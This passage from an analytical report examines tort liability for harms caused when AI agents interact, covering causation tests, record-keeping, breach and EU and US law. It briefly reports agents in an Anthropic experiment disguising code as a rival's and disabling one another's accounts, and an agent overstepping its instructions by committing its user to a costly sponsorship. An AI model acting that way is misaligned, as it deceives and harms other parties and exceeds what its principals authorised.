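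Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A court would also need the agent's version and the time.

Part of the technology for this reconstruction exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. In such tracing systems, the first program gives a request an identification number, and every later program copies the number into its own log. An investigator with access to all the logs can then follow the request from company to company. But the conventions do not require anyone to keep logs or share them.

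A log is much less useful if nobody can tell whose agent made an entry. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals, some agents disguised their code as a rival's. Digital signatures could make this kind of disguise harder. Each agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and a public register would link the key to a company. But the signature would not show whether the agent was following its owner's instructions or an attacker's.

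The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, agent identity and authentication are a core research priority of the initiative, and a NIST concept paper describes how existing identity standards could be adapted to groups of agents. In August, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still listed agent identity standards as a gap in the infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

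Handover logs would miss some interaction harms. Two pricing programs that read each other's public prices never hand anything over, so no identification number passes between them. The marketplace would have to record which prices each program read and when it changed its own.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The most useful records are often the most sensitive. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from the full records, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 19%. Those inputs might include a patient's medical details or the highest price a company is willing to pay. The supplier in the drug shortage would also want to hide its rule for detecting hoarders, since customers could use it to avoid detection.

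As a compromise, each firm could keep its own records and give the platform operator only a *hash* of each one, a short code computed from the record that no longer matches if anyone alters it. After an accident, a court could order the firm to produce the record and check it against the hash. This would reveal tampering without exposing every record in advance. But a hash cannot show that the original record was complete or recover one that the firm has deleted, so courts would still need rules on what to presume when evidence is missing.

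Keeping records longer increases the risk of a leak, but deleting them early can destroy evidence. US authorities had Navinder Sarao arrested nearly five years after the flash crash. If AI agents had been involved and their operators had deleted all messages after six months, investigators would have had little to examine.

Reading the records may cost more than storing them. The experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each hand-crafted log, which had 33 steps on average. At that rate, one expert would need about 517 hours, or thirteen 40-hour weeks, to read 1,000 logs. Few people with a small claim could pay for that. Automated methods could narrow the search. On one set of logs with full records, the method of Jin and colleagues ranked the right step first in 36% of cases and in its top five in 78%, which is accurate enough to show an expert where to start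 reading.

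## Proving that one system among several caused the harm

Once the records show what each program did, the claimant has to prove that a defendant's conduct probably contributed to the harm. This is usually much easier when two systems were responding to each other in a loop than when many similar systems were involved.

### Two systems in a loop

To apply the but-for test, a court imagines that the defendant had corrected its wrongful conduct only as far as the law requires, as the defence lawyer Weigand (2019) explains in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*. In the drug shortage, the court would imagine the hospital using a careful ordering program rather than no program at all.

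If that program's figure had been 1.0 instead of 1.5, the shortage would not have grown, so the hospital's carelessness is a but-for cause. The supplier's carelessness could be one too, because a harm can have many but-for causes.

The two firms can both be liable even if they planned nothing together. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two people on noisy motorcycles passed a horse-drawn wagon, one on each side. The frightened horses ran away and injured the claimant. A Massachusetts court held both riders liable, although nobody could tell how much of the injury each had caused.

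But the test can fail even in a loop of two, if careful programs would have been only slightly milder. Suppose a careful hospital's figure is 1.3, a careful supplier's is 0.7, and the patient goes untreated once the hospital is more than 12 boxes short. Starting from a shortfall of 10 boxes, the possible outcomes are:

| Hospital's program | Supplier's program | Loop gain | Shortfall after ten rounds |
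|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (1.5) | Careless (0.8) | 1.20 | 62 boxes |
| Careful (1.3) | Careless (0.8) | 1.04 | 15 boxes |
| Careless (1.5) | Careful (0.7) | 1.05 | 16 boxes |
| Careful (1.3) | Careful (0.7) | 0.91 | 4 boxes |

The patient would have received the drug if both firms had been careful, but not if only one had been. Each firm can therefore say that its own carelessness made no difference.

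A claim can also fail because outcomes vary by chance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to investigate causation by reviewing prompts and testing different scenarios, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). In the earlier replay example, the harm occurred in 60% of runs with the original agent and 40% with its replacement. On the simplest reading, 40 of every 60 harms would have happened with the replacement too, so the original agent probably made no difference in the actual incident.

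In cases about toxic substances, US courts have generally let a jury find causation if exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, according to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. By the same reasoning, the replacement agent would have to cause harm in fewer than 30% of runs. Other evidence, such as a log that shows why the agent acted, could still change the answer.

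### Twenty people and a bus

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton devised a well-known example in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff, although thirteen would have been enough. The blog *The law of causation* takes the example from her article *Unnecessary Causes* (2013).

Anna is one of the twenty. Without her, nineteen people would have pushed and the bus would still have gone over, so she fails the but-for test. So does everyone else, which leads to the absurd result that nobody caused the bus to fall. At least eight people would have had to stop pushing to save it.

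The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985, gives a more sensible answer. Anna and any twelve of the others can push the bus over, but those twelve would fail without her. She is therefore a necessary member of a sufficient group, so she counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the other nineteen.

The test works the same way for many programs. Suppose a supplier can provide 3,000 extra boxes before patients go without, and programs at fifty hospitals each order 100 extra. The total is 5,000, so removing one hospital's order still leaves a shortage. But the orders from any 31 hospitals total 3,100 boxes, which is enough to cause a shortage, and no group of 31 could cause one without every member's order.

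The NESS test also solves the problem of the two slightly careless firms. The hospital's figure of 1.5 would have produced a growing shortage even with a careful supplier, and the supplier's 0.8 would have done so even with a careful hospital. Each firm's carelessness is therefore a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce a growing shortage.

These difficulties arise because the harm has a threshold. If each sale in a crash instead pushes the price down a little further, every seller is a but-for cause of a small part of the fall, and the dispute is about the size of each part.

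### How the UK Supreme Court used the idea

In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court adopted the bus example in a dispute about Covid-19. Many businesses had insurance against losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have closed businesses across the country in 2020 even without the cases near any one business, so those cases failed the but-for test and the insurers owed nothing.

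The court rejected this argument, which would have worked in every part of the country and so implied that local cases caused no closures anywhere. It held that the government had acted because of all the known cases together, and that each case was an equally effective cause of the decision, although none was necessary or sufficient by itself. A business therefore only needed to show that at least one person within the distance had caught the disease before the government acted.

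The insurers had also asked the court to weigh the few local cases against the many elsewhere, which the judges thought unworkable and unreasonable. They also overruled a 2010 decision about a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans, in which an insurer had avoided paying for losses that the damage to the rest of the city would have caused anyway. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, had both accepted the insurer's argument in that case, one as a judge and the other as an arbitrator.

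The ruling helps people harmed by interactions between AI systems, because it establishes that English law can recognise a cause that was neither necessary nor sufficient. But the case concerned what insurance contracts covered, and the UK Supreme Court relied partly on the contracts' commercial purpose. A court may hesitate to use the same reasoning to hold a hospital that placed one of fifty orders liable for the whole shortage, because the hospital, unlike an insurer, has not accepted a premium to cover the risk.

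### Two fires and seven polluters

A Minnesota court faced a version of the problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the claimant's property. Since the other fire would have done the same damage, the railway's fire failed the but-for test. The court held that the railway was still liable if its fire had been a "material or substantial factor" in the damage.

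The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* are influential summaries of US law, included this *substantial-factor test* in its first and second Restatements of tort law, in 1934 and 1965. Weigand points out that the test had two purposes. It allowed claims like the one in *Anderson*, for which the but-for test is too strict, and it excluded but-for causes that were too trivial to matter. It could therefore make a claim easier or harder to prove. In the crowd of fifty hospitals, juries could disagree about whether 2% of the extra orders is substantial, and the test gives no way to tell which jury is right.

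The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court largely abandoned the substantial-factor test in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). A jury had found that a nurse practitioner carelessly failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, but that her failure did not cause the patient's death. The family argued that the judge should have told the jury to apply the substantial-factor test because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed, holding that the but-for test works in most cases with several causes and that the substantial-factor test is confusing.

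The court kept an exception for cases involving toxic substances, as Creedon and Gazda (2021) note in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*. Two judges wanted to keep the substantial contributing factor test for a wider range of cases. According to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, they feared that dropping it would hurt claimants with legitimate cases.

The third Restatement, published in 2010, replaced the test with more exact rules. Section 26 states the but-for test. Section 27 adds that if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. This covers the two fires but, as worded, not one hospital's 100 boxes, which would have been harmless alone.

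An official comment goes further, describing seven companies that each discharge one unit of pollution into a river when five units are enough to cause injury. Each company counts as a cause because it is a necessary part of some group of five. This is in effect the NESS test, and it would cover the fifty hospitals.

Weigand objects that the comment contradicts the wording of section 27, rests on few decided cases, and weakens the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. He represented the defendants in *Doull*, but the US Supreme Court expressed a similar view in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). It said that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome is not, strictly speaking, a cause of it, though it accepted that courts sometimes need a less demanding standard. The UK Supreme Court was much more willing to call such conduct a cause.

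The NESS test can also count very small contributors as causes. Suppose a village clinic ordered five extra boxes in the same week as the fifty hospitals. Thirty hospitals' orders would have reached the limit of 3,000 exactly, and the clinic's five boxes would have pushed the total over it, so the clinic is a NESS cause. Section 36 of the Restatement excludes liability for a trivial contribution when other causes would have been enough without it. If the shortage would not have happened without the clinic's order, the order would be a but-for cause and section 36 would not exclude liability.

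Courts have treated cases in which two causes, each sufficient to produce the harm, occur at the same time as rare. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, suggests that modern forensic methods seldom show two causes to be simultaneous. Having many similar programs could make such cases more common, because copies of one program tend to react to the same event at the same moment.

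### Material contribution, if everyone was careless

Under the English doctrine of *material contribution to damage*, which the taskforce thinks could apply to AI, a claimant has to prove only that a defendant's breach probably made a material contribution to the harm. That contribution doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient by itself. Courts have mainly used the doctrine for industrial disease and clinical negligence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

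The taskforce's example involves two waste plants, one with human staff and the other run by an AI system. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes how both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, the but-for test would work too. For example, if the limit is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, removing either discharge keeps pollution below the limit.

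Adding a third plant shows why the material contribution doctrine is useful. The total rises to 180, and removing any one plant leaves 120, which is still over the limit. Each plant's 60 units were neither necessary for the harm nor enough to cause it alone. Each plant could avoid liability under the but-for test, but all three materially contributed to the harm. The use of AI in one plant doesn't change this reasoning.

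But if all fifty hospitals used their programs carefully, none was in breach and the doctrine gives the patient nothing. The position is uncertain if only some were careless. Compare two versions of the shortage, in which the careful hospitals also ordered 100 extra boxes each because they had more patients:

- If 25 hospitals were careful and 25 careless, the careful ones ordered 2,500 extra boxes, which the supplier could have absorbed. The careless hospitals together caused the shortage.
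- If 35 were careful and 15 careless, the careful ones ordered 3,500. Patients would have gone without even if nobody had been careless.

In the version with 35 careful hospitals, the 15 careless ones can argue that the patient would have suffered the same harm without any wrongdoing. *Anderson* suggests that they would still count as causes in the United States, since the railway was liable even though the other fire may have been nobody's fault. But what they would have to pay is unsettled. *Damages* (Sebok, 2024) describes a draft of a later Restatement that took no position on this question because two principles conflict. Wrongdoers should repair the harm they cause, but they should not have to pay for a loss that would have happened naturally.

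### Rules for an unknown culprit

Courts have also relaxed the rules when a claimant cannot find out who caused the harm. These are the leading cases:

| Case | What happened | What nobody could prove | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948) | Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye | Whose gun it came from | Each hunter was liable unless he proved that he had not fired the pellet |
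| *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California, 1980) | A woman became ill after her mother took the drug DES while pregnant | Which of many companies had made it | Manufacturers could be liable according to their shares of the market |
| *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (House of Lords, 2002) | Workers developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos | Which exposure had caused it | An employer was liable if its breach had materially increased the risk |

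The rule in *Summers* is now well established. Sanders (2009), in *The Controversial Comment C*, calls the third Restatement's version "hardly controversial". It requires the claimant to sue all the defendants who wrongfully exposed them to the risk, and to prove that at least one of those defendants caused the harm. Each defendant must then prove that it was not responsible.

These rules make up for missing evidence. A slow-motion film of the hunt would have shown which hunter caused the injury. Even a complete record of the drug shortage would not clear anyone, because it would show that the fifty orders together exhausted the supply. The whole group causes an interaction harm, but Kohn notes that the *Summers* rule applies only when just one of the parties can be the cause.

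*Sindell* fits no better, because it deals with uncertainty about whether a company supplied the drug at all, whereas there is no doubt that each hospital placed its order. *Fairchild* is closer, since several exposures to asbestos might have contributed to one cancer, and the taskforce thinks the *Fairchild* rule could apply to AI. But a claimant needs that rule only if they cannot prove an actual contribution. Here it is proven that the fifty orders contributed, so material contribution to damage is the more natural doctrine.

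The rules for an unknown culprit could still help in other disputes about AI agents. If one of three companies' agents deleted a customer's files and the logs are missing, the customer is in much the same position as the man in *Summers*. The customer would have to show that all three companies had been careless, for example by giving their agents permission to delete files the agents had no reason to touch.

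### Does another firm's algorithm break the chain?

A defendant whose carelessness was a factual cause can still argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. In the drug shortage, the hospital might argue that the chain broke when the supplier's program cut deliveries.

Under section 29 of the third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. A court would therefore ask what made the hospital's conduct careless. If the hospital failed to guard against the risk that suppliers would react badly to sudden large orders, the supplier's cut falls within that risk and is unlikely to break the chain of causation. If the hospital was careless only because its program stored patients' names insecurely, the shortage is outside the scope of its liability.

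The patient would not have to show that the hospital could have predicted every step. Massachusetts courts, for example, ask whether the general character and probability of the injury were foreseeable, not whether the particular act that caused it was. This matters when AI systems interact because a company may know that other programs will react to its own without knowing which ones or in what order.

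The taskforce distinguishes misuse of AI from its autonomous acts. Whittaker notes that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was obviously dangerous. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The distinction does not settle the question for another company's program, which fits neither situation exactly because it acts automatically but the defendant does not control it.

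In *Scott v Shepherd*, an English case from 1773, Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. It landed near a stall, and someone threw it away to protect himself and the goods. A second person did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable, treating the other two throws as natural reactions to the danger he had created. The case is a useful comparison for automated systems because a program that cuts deliveries whenever orders jump reacts even more predictably than a frightened person.

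A loop makes it especially hard to argue that the chain of causation was broken. The supplier's first cut came after the hospital's first large order, but the hospital's second large order came after that cut, so each firm could say that the other's program had intervened. If a court accepted both arguments, neither firm would be liable for a harm that both had helped to cause. The court would therefore probably treat routine automatic reactions as part of the chain.

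Human decisions could change the answer. If the supplier's staff saw an alarm, understood that patients were at risk and deliberately let the cuts continue, the hospital could argue more strongly that their choice broke the chain of causation. If they carelessly missed the alarm, a court could more easily treat their mistake as another contributing cause. A trader who deliberately set a program to mislead other programs would be closer to the bad actor in the taskforce's example, even though the program placed every order automatically.

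## Whether anyone was at fault when every part met its standard

The rules that make causation easier to prove, including material contribution, all require a wrongdoer. If every program passed its tests, the patient in the drug shortage has to show that a careful firm would have done more.

### Is breach harder to prove than causation?

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI's causation problems resemble those in medical negligence, where courts already deal with treatments whose effect on a patient is uncertain. Courts have fewer substitutes for proof of breach than for proof of causation. The main one is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that seldom happens without it. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show what the staff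 had done wrong. But the defendant must normally have controlled whatever caused the accident, and neither firm in the drug shortage controlled the loop between their systems.

When carelessness is easy to show, causation can be harder to prove. The fund company in the 2010 flash crash had previously used a safer selling method, which is some evidence of breach, but researchers still dispute how much its selling contributed. Two slightly careless firms can also each show that the harm would have happened even if they had been careful. In most interaction harms, carelessness is harder to show, because a firm whose program passed its tests can start its defence with the results.

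### When passing the tests is not enough

Meeting an industry's standard is evidence of care, but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but a US appeals court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. US courts generally treat compliance with safety laws in the same way. A trading firm could therefore be careless even if it met every testing rule in the EU's RTS 6, which does not require tests against other firms' algorithms.

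A claimant would also argue that this kind of interaction was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's view that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could predict the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties. Foreseeability is fairly easy to show in the drug shortage, because supply-chain researchers have described since the 1990s how rationing leads customers to inflate their orders. The supplier could therefore have expected a rule like the hospital's without knowing about it.

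The cost of a precaution matters too. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a cap on how fast the hospital's program can raise its orders would cost $2,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a shortage that does $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so leaving out the cap looks careless.

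But the probability depends on which suppliers the program orders from. If only a tenth as many suppliers rationed sharply, the chance might be 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm $1,000, less than the cost of the cap. The hospital can estimate the probability without knowing any supplier's exact rule, but it needs some idea of how suppliers usually behave.

### Does the duty have a boundary?

A firm might reply that this reasoning would make it responsible for studying every system its own might interact with. The 2.6 million agents on the social network Moltbook could form about 3.4 trillion pairs, and no company could test its agent against each possible partner. After an accident, it is easy to identify the one combination that someone should have tested.

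English courts do not require firms to prevent every foreseeable harm. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. The club knew this could happen, but batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been careless, because the risk was so small.

The objection is strong against a duty to test every combination, but weaker against a duty to limit what one's own program can do. The hospital's cap works whichever supplier is on the other side, and takes the same effort whether there are three suppliers or three thousand. However, some limits depend on the size of the group, as with the programs that were stable in a group of ten but not twelve. A platform operator can count the programs on its platform more easily than any one firm, so a court might reasonably expect the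 operator to act first.

Liability can also discourage firms from looking for these problems. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers who fear being sued have less reason to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. A firm that finds a danger through an interaction test creates evidence that the danger was foreseeable. A court can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by asking what the firm should have known, but that is hard to judge if nobody in the industry has run the test.

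### Why tort law often refuses purely financial loss

Claims for purely financial loss often fail before the court reaches breach, because the defendant owed no duty to prevent that kind of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a factory for over fourteen hours. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that the power cut damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

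Judges worry about the number of possible claims. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A power cut or a cloud outage can stop thousands of businesses from trading, and they may be able to protect themselves more cheaply through contracts or insurance.

One person's financial loss can also be another's gain. An investor who sold a share for a tenth of its value in the flash crash lost what the buyer gained, and a shop that was offline during the Amazon Web Services outage may have lost a sale to a rival. The investor still has a grievance, but society loses less than the investor does. But when a patient's health suffers because they go untreated, nobody else gains the health they lose.

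The rule has exceptions, such as when a professional takes responsibility for advice on which a client relies. But strangers whose programs interact on a network seldom have such a relationship. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents from a Los Angeles suburb. The same reasoning would defeat many outage claims, no matter how careless the provider was.

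Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury if an AI model behaves much like a person committing serious wrongdoing. This could help a business if another company's agent deliberately disabled its accounts, but it would not help investors in a flash crash caused by programs trading normally.

### When is a part defective?

Someone who brings a claim for a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to identify a defect. US courts apply the *component parts doctrine* to companies that supply parts for other companies' products. In the American Law Institute's version, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the larger product, and fitting the part made the product defective and caused the harm.

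For example, the doctrine protects the maker of an ordinary electric motor that another company builds into a badly designed saw. Without it, the motor company would have to become an expert in every customer's product, whereas the saw company already knows how it will use the motor.

This division of responsibility works badly when an AI agent chooses its partners while it runs. A travel-booking agent might select one company's payment agent for one booking and another's for the next. No engineer has assembled the agents into a finished product, so the injured person may have nobody in the saw company's position to sue. The company that released the travel-booking agent is the nearest equivalent, but it may never have heard of the payment agent.

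The asbestos case *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) suggests how courts might respond. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or the manufacturer played a substantial role in creating the harmful combination. Both programs in the drug shortage contributed substantially, but the patient would still have to prove that one of them was defective.

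In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court required manufacturers to warn of some dangers from parts they had not supplied. The duty arises if a product needs such a part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and users are unlikely to realise this. An agent that cannot do its job without other companies' agents resembles a product that needs an outside part. But its maker could warn only of dangers it had reason to know about.

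### What the EU's Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An earlier product remains under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product in Article 4, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product for their own use, so the hospital could count as one if it wrote its own ordering program.

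Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The patient could therefore argue that a hospital's program should be safe with the suppliers it is likely to deal with. But these are only factors in the court's decision, and they do not determine how safe the program had to be.

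Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for a defective part connected to its product within the manufacturer's control. Under the preamble, merely making a connection possible, or not forbidding it, does not amount to consent. A company whose agent can call any other agent is therefore not automatically responsible for defects in all of them. But if its agent chose another agent and connected to it, a claimant could argue that the company itself made the connection, and courts will have to decide whether that argument works.

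#### Defences and presumptions

Article 11 gives the maker of a defective part a defence if the design of the larger product, or the instructions of its manufacturer, caused the defect. All manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Under the preamble, this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company actually knew. In the drug shortage, the hospital would argue that the danger was undiscoverable because the supplier kept its rule secret. The patient would answer that a simulation with several plausible figures would have revealed it.

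A manufacturer can normally also escape liability if the defect arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. These exceptions could matter a great deal for interaction harms, because one company's update can make another company's unchanged program dangerous. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage.

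Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
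- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they need to prove is likely.

These presumptions would help a patient who could not explain how a learning program chose its orders. They would help less if the records were complete and the parties disagreed only about how safe the program should have been.

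#### Who can claim, and for what

Only people can claim for their losses under the directive, so a company that suffers damage needs another legal route. The directive also covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient becomes seriously ill after missing treatment | Yes |
| Two agents together delete a family's only copy of its photos | Yes |
| The same agents delete a self-employed designer's work files | No, because the data had a professional use |
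| An investor sells shares far too cheaply in a flash crash | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A tenant pays too much because pricing programs keep rents high | No, for the same reason |

Even for covered losses, the claimant must establish a defect and causation, with the help of any presumption that applies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Most of the real cases of interacting trading, pricing and cloud programs therefore fall outside the directive.

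National laws are also late. Less than four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so claimants in some countries may have to rely on the old rules until then.

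The national versions may also differ. Finland will still deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### California's AB 316 and the EU's withdrawn proposal

California has dealt with a narrower problem, the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using that defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), linked the law to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

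AB 316 does little for victims of interaction harms, because it leaves the most useful defences in place. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that its program acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the combination, that its program did not cause the injury, or that the supplier was more to blame. Yao notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers.

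The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. But claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself, which for most interaction harms is harder than proving that causal link. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal could have helped claimants recover financial losses where national law already allowed such claims.

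Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The AI Act may prevent some accidents, but it does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

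### Three proposals, applied to AI systems that interact

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch thinks AI agents are enough like ordinary products that tort law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is similarly confident in English law as it stands. Existing rules can deal with harm from an interaction if one firm ignored a known danger or a cheap safeguard. But treating inadequate data as a defect would not help the patient in the drug shortage, because neither program had learned from bad data. If both firms were careful, the patient would get no compensation under English negligence law. The taskforce accepts that result for harms that are nobody's fault.

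Ramakrishnan also defends negligence as the main basis for liability, but wants courts to add a *malfunction doctrine*. If an AI model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. This would suit the agents in Anthropic's experiment that disabled one another's accounts, since a victim could point to the sabotage without explaining how the developer had gone wrong in training. It would suit the drug shortage much less well, because each order and each reduced delivery was ordinary behaviour and only the combination was dangerous. A court could extend the rule to the behaviour of a whole group of agents, which would be simplest if one company ran them all.

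Yao would make liability depend on how a person and an AI system worked together. If the person controlled each step, ordinary product rules apply. If the person set a goal and the agent chose the means, the court asks whether the person controlled or approved those means. If the person followed the AI's advice, the court asks whether the system made its uncertainty clear. If the agent abandoned the person's goal, the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

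In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao's approach is useful in this case because we can tell from the log where the agent went beyond its instructions. But in the drug shortage, both programs stayed within their instructions. Yao says little about harms between AI systems, except that chains of delegation and messages between agents will complicate the evidence.

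Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would keep tamper-evident logs and make agents ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. If logs were missing, courts could presume they would have counted against the developer. These safeguards could expose or interrupt some interaction harms, but a confirmation rule has to fit the way the loop grows. Suppose the hospital's program needed approval for any order more than 50 boxes above normal. Its extra orders would grow from 15 boxes to 18, then about 22, and would not pass 50 until the eighth order, when the hospital was already about 36 boxes short. If staff had to approve any second increase in a row, they would see the problem when the shortfall was 12 boxes, just before the patient went untreated.

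## Dividing the loss, and paying when nobody was at fault

Suppose the patient in the drug shortage proves that several firms were careless and that each contributed to the injury. The court must still decide which firms the patient can collect from and how much each firm ultimately pays. These decisions matter most when one of the firms has no money, which could happen often if small companies with few assets can release AI agents.

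### One bankrupt firm, four outcomes

Suppose a court finds firm A 60% responsible for a loss of 100 and firms B and C 20% each, but C is bankrupt and can pay nothing. Under *several liability*, each firm owes only its own share, so the claimant gets 80. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full 100 from A or B, and that firm then brings a *contribution claim* to recover the others' shares.

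Someone still has to bear C's missing 20. If B pays the claimant and can recover only A's own share, B bears C's share as well as its own. A court may instead divide the missing 20 between A and B in proportion to their shares, 15 to A and 5 to B. Some US states compromise by imposing joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of the fault, often 50%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Claimant loses |
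|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint and several; B pays first and recovers only A's own share | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Joint and several; A and B split the missing share | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Joint liability only for firms above 50% | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Joint and several liability protects the claimant, who did nothing wrong. It also gives firms a reason to deal only with partners that have money or insurance, though an AI agent that picks its partners while it works may have no time to check their finances. The rule can be harsh. If fifty careless hospitals caused a shortage and only one was solvent, that hospital might have to pay for the whole injury although its share was 2%.

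In England, the rules for dividing a loss don't make a careful firm pay. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows contribution claims only against someone who is also liable for the same damage. The court then sets a "just and equitable" share based on how blameworthy each party was and how large a part it played in causing the damage.

### Measuring each party's part in the cause

Judges usually estimate causal shares by impression, but there are formulas for calculating them. The best known is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. A party's share is the loss it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

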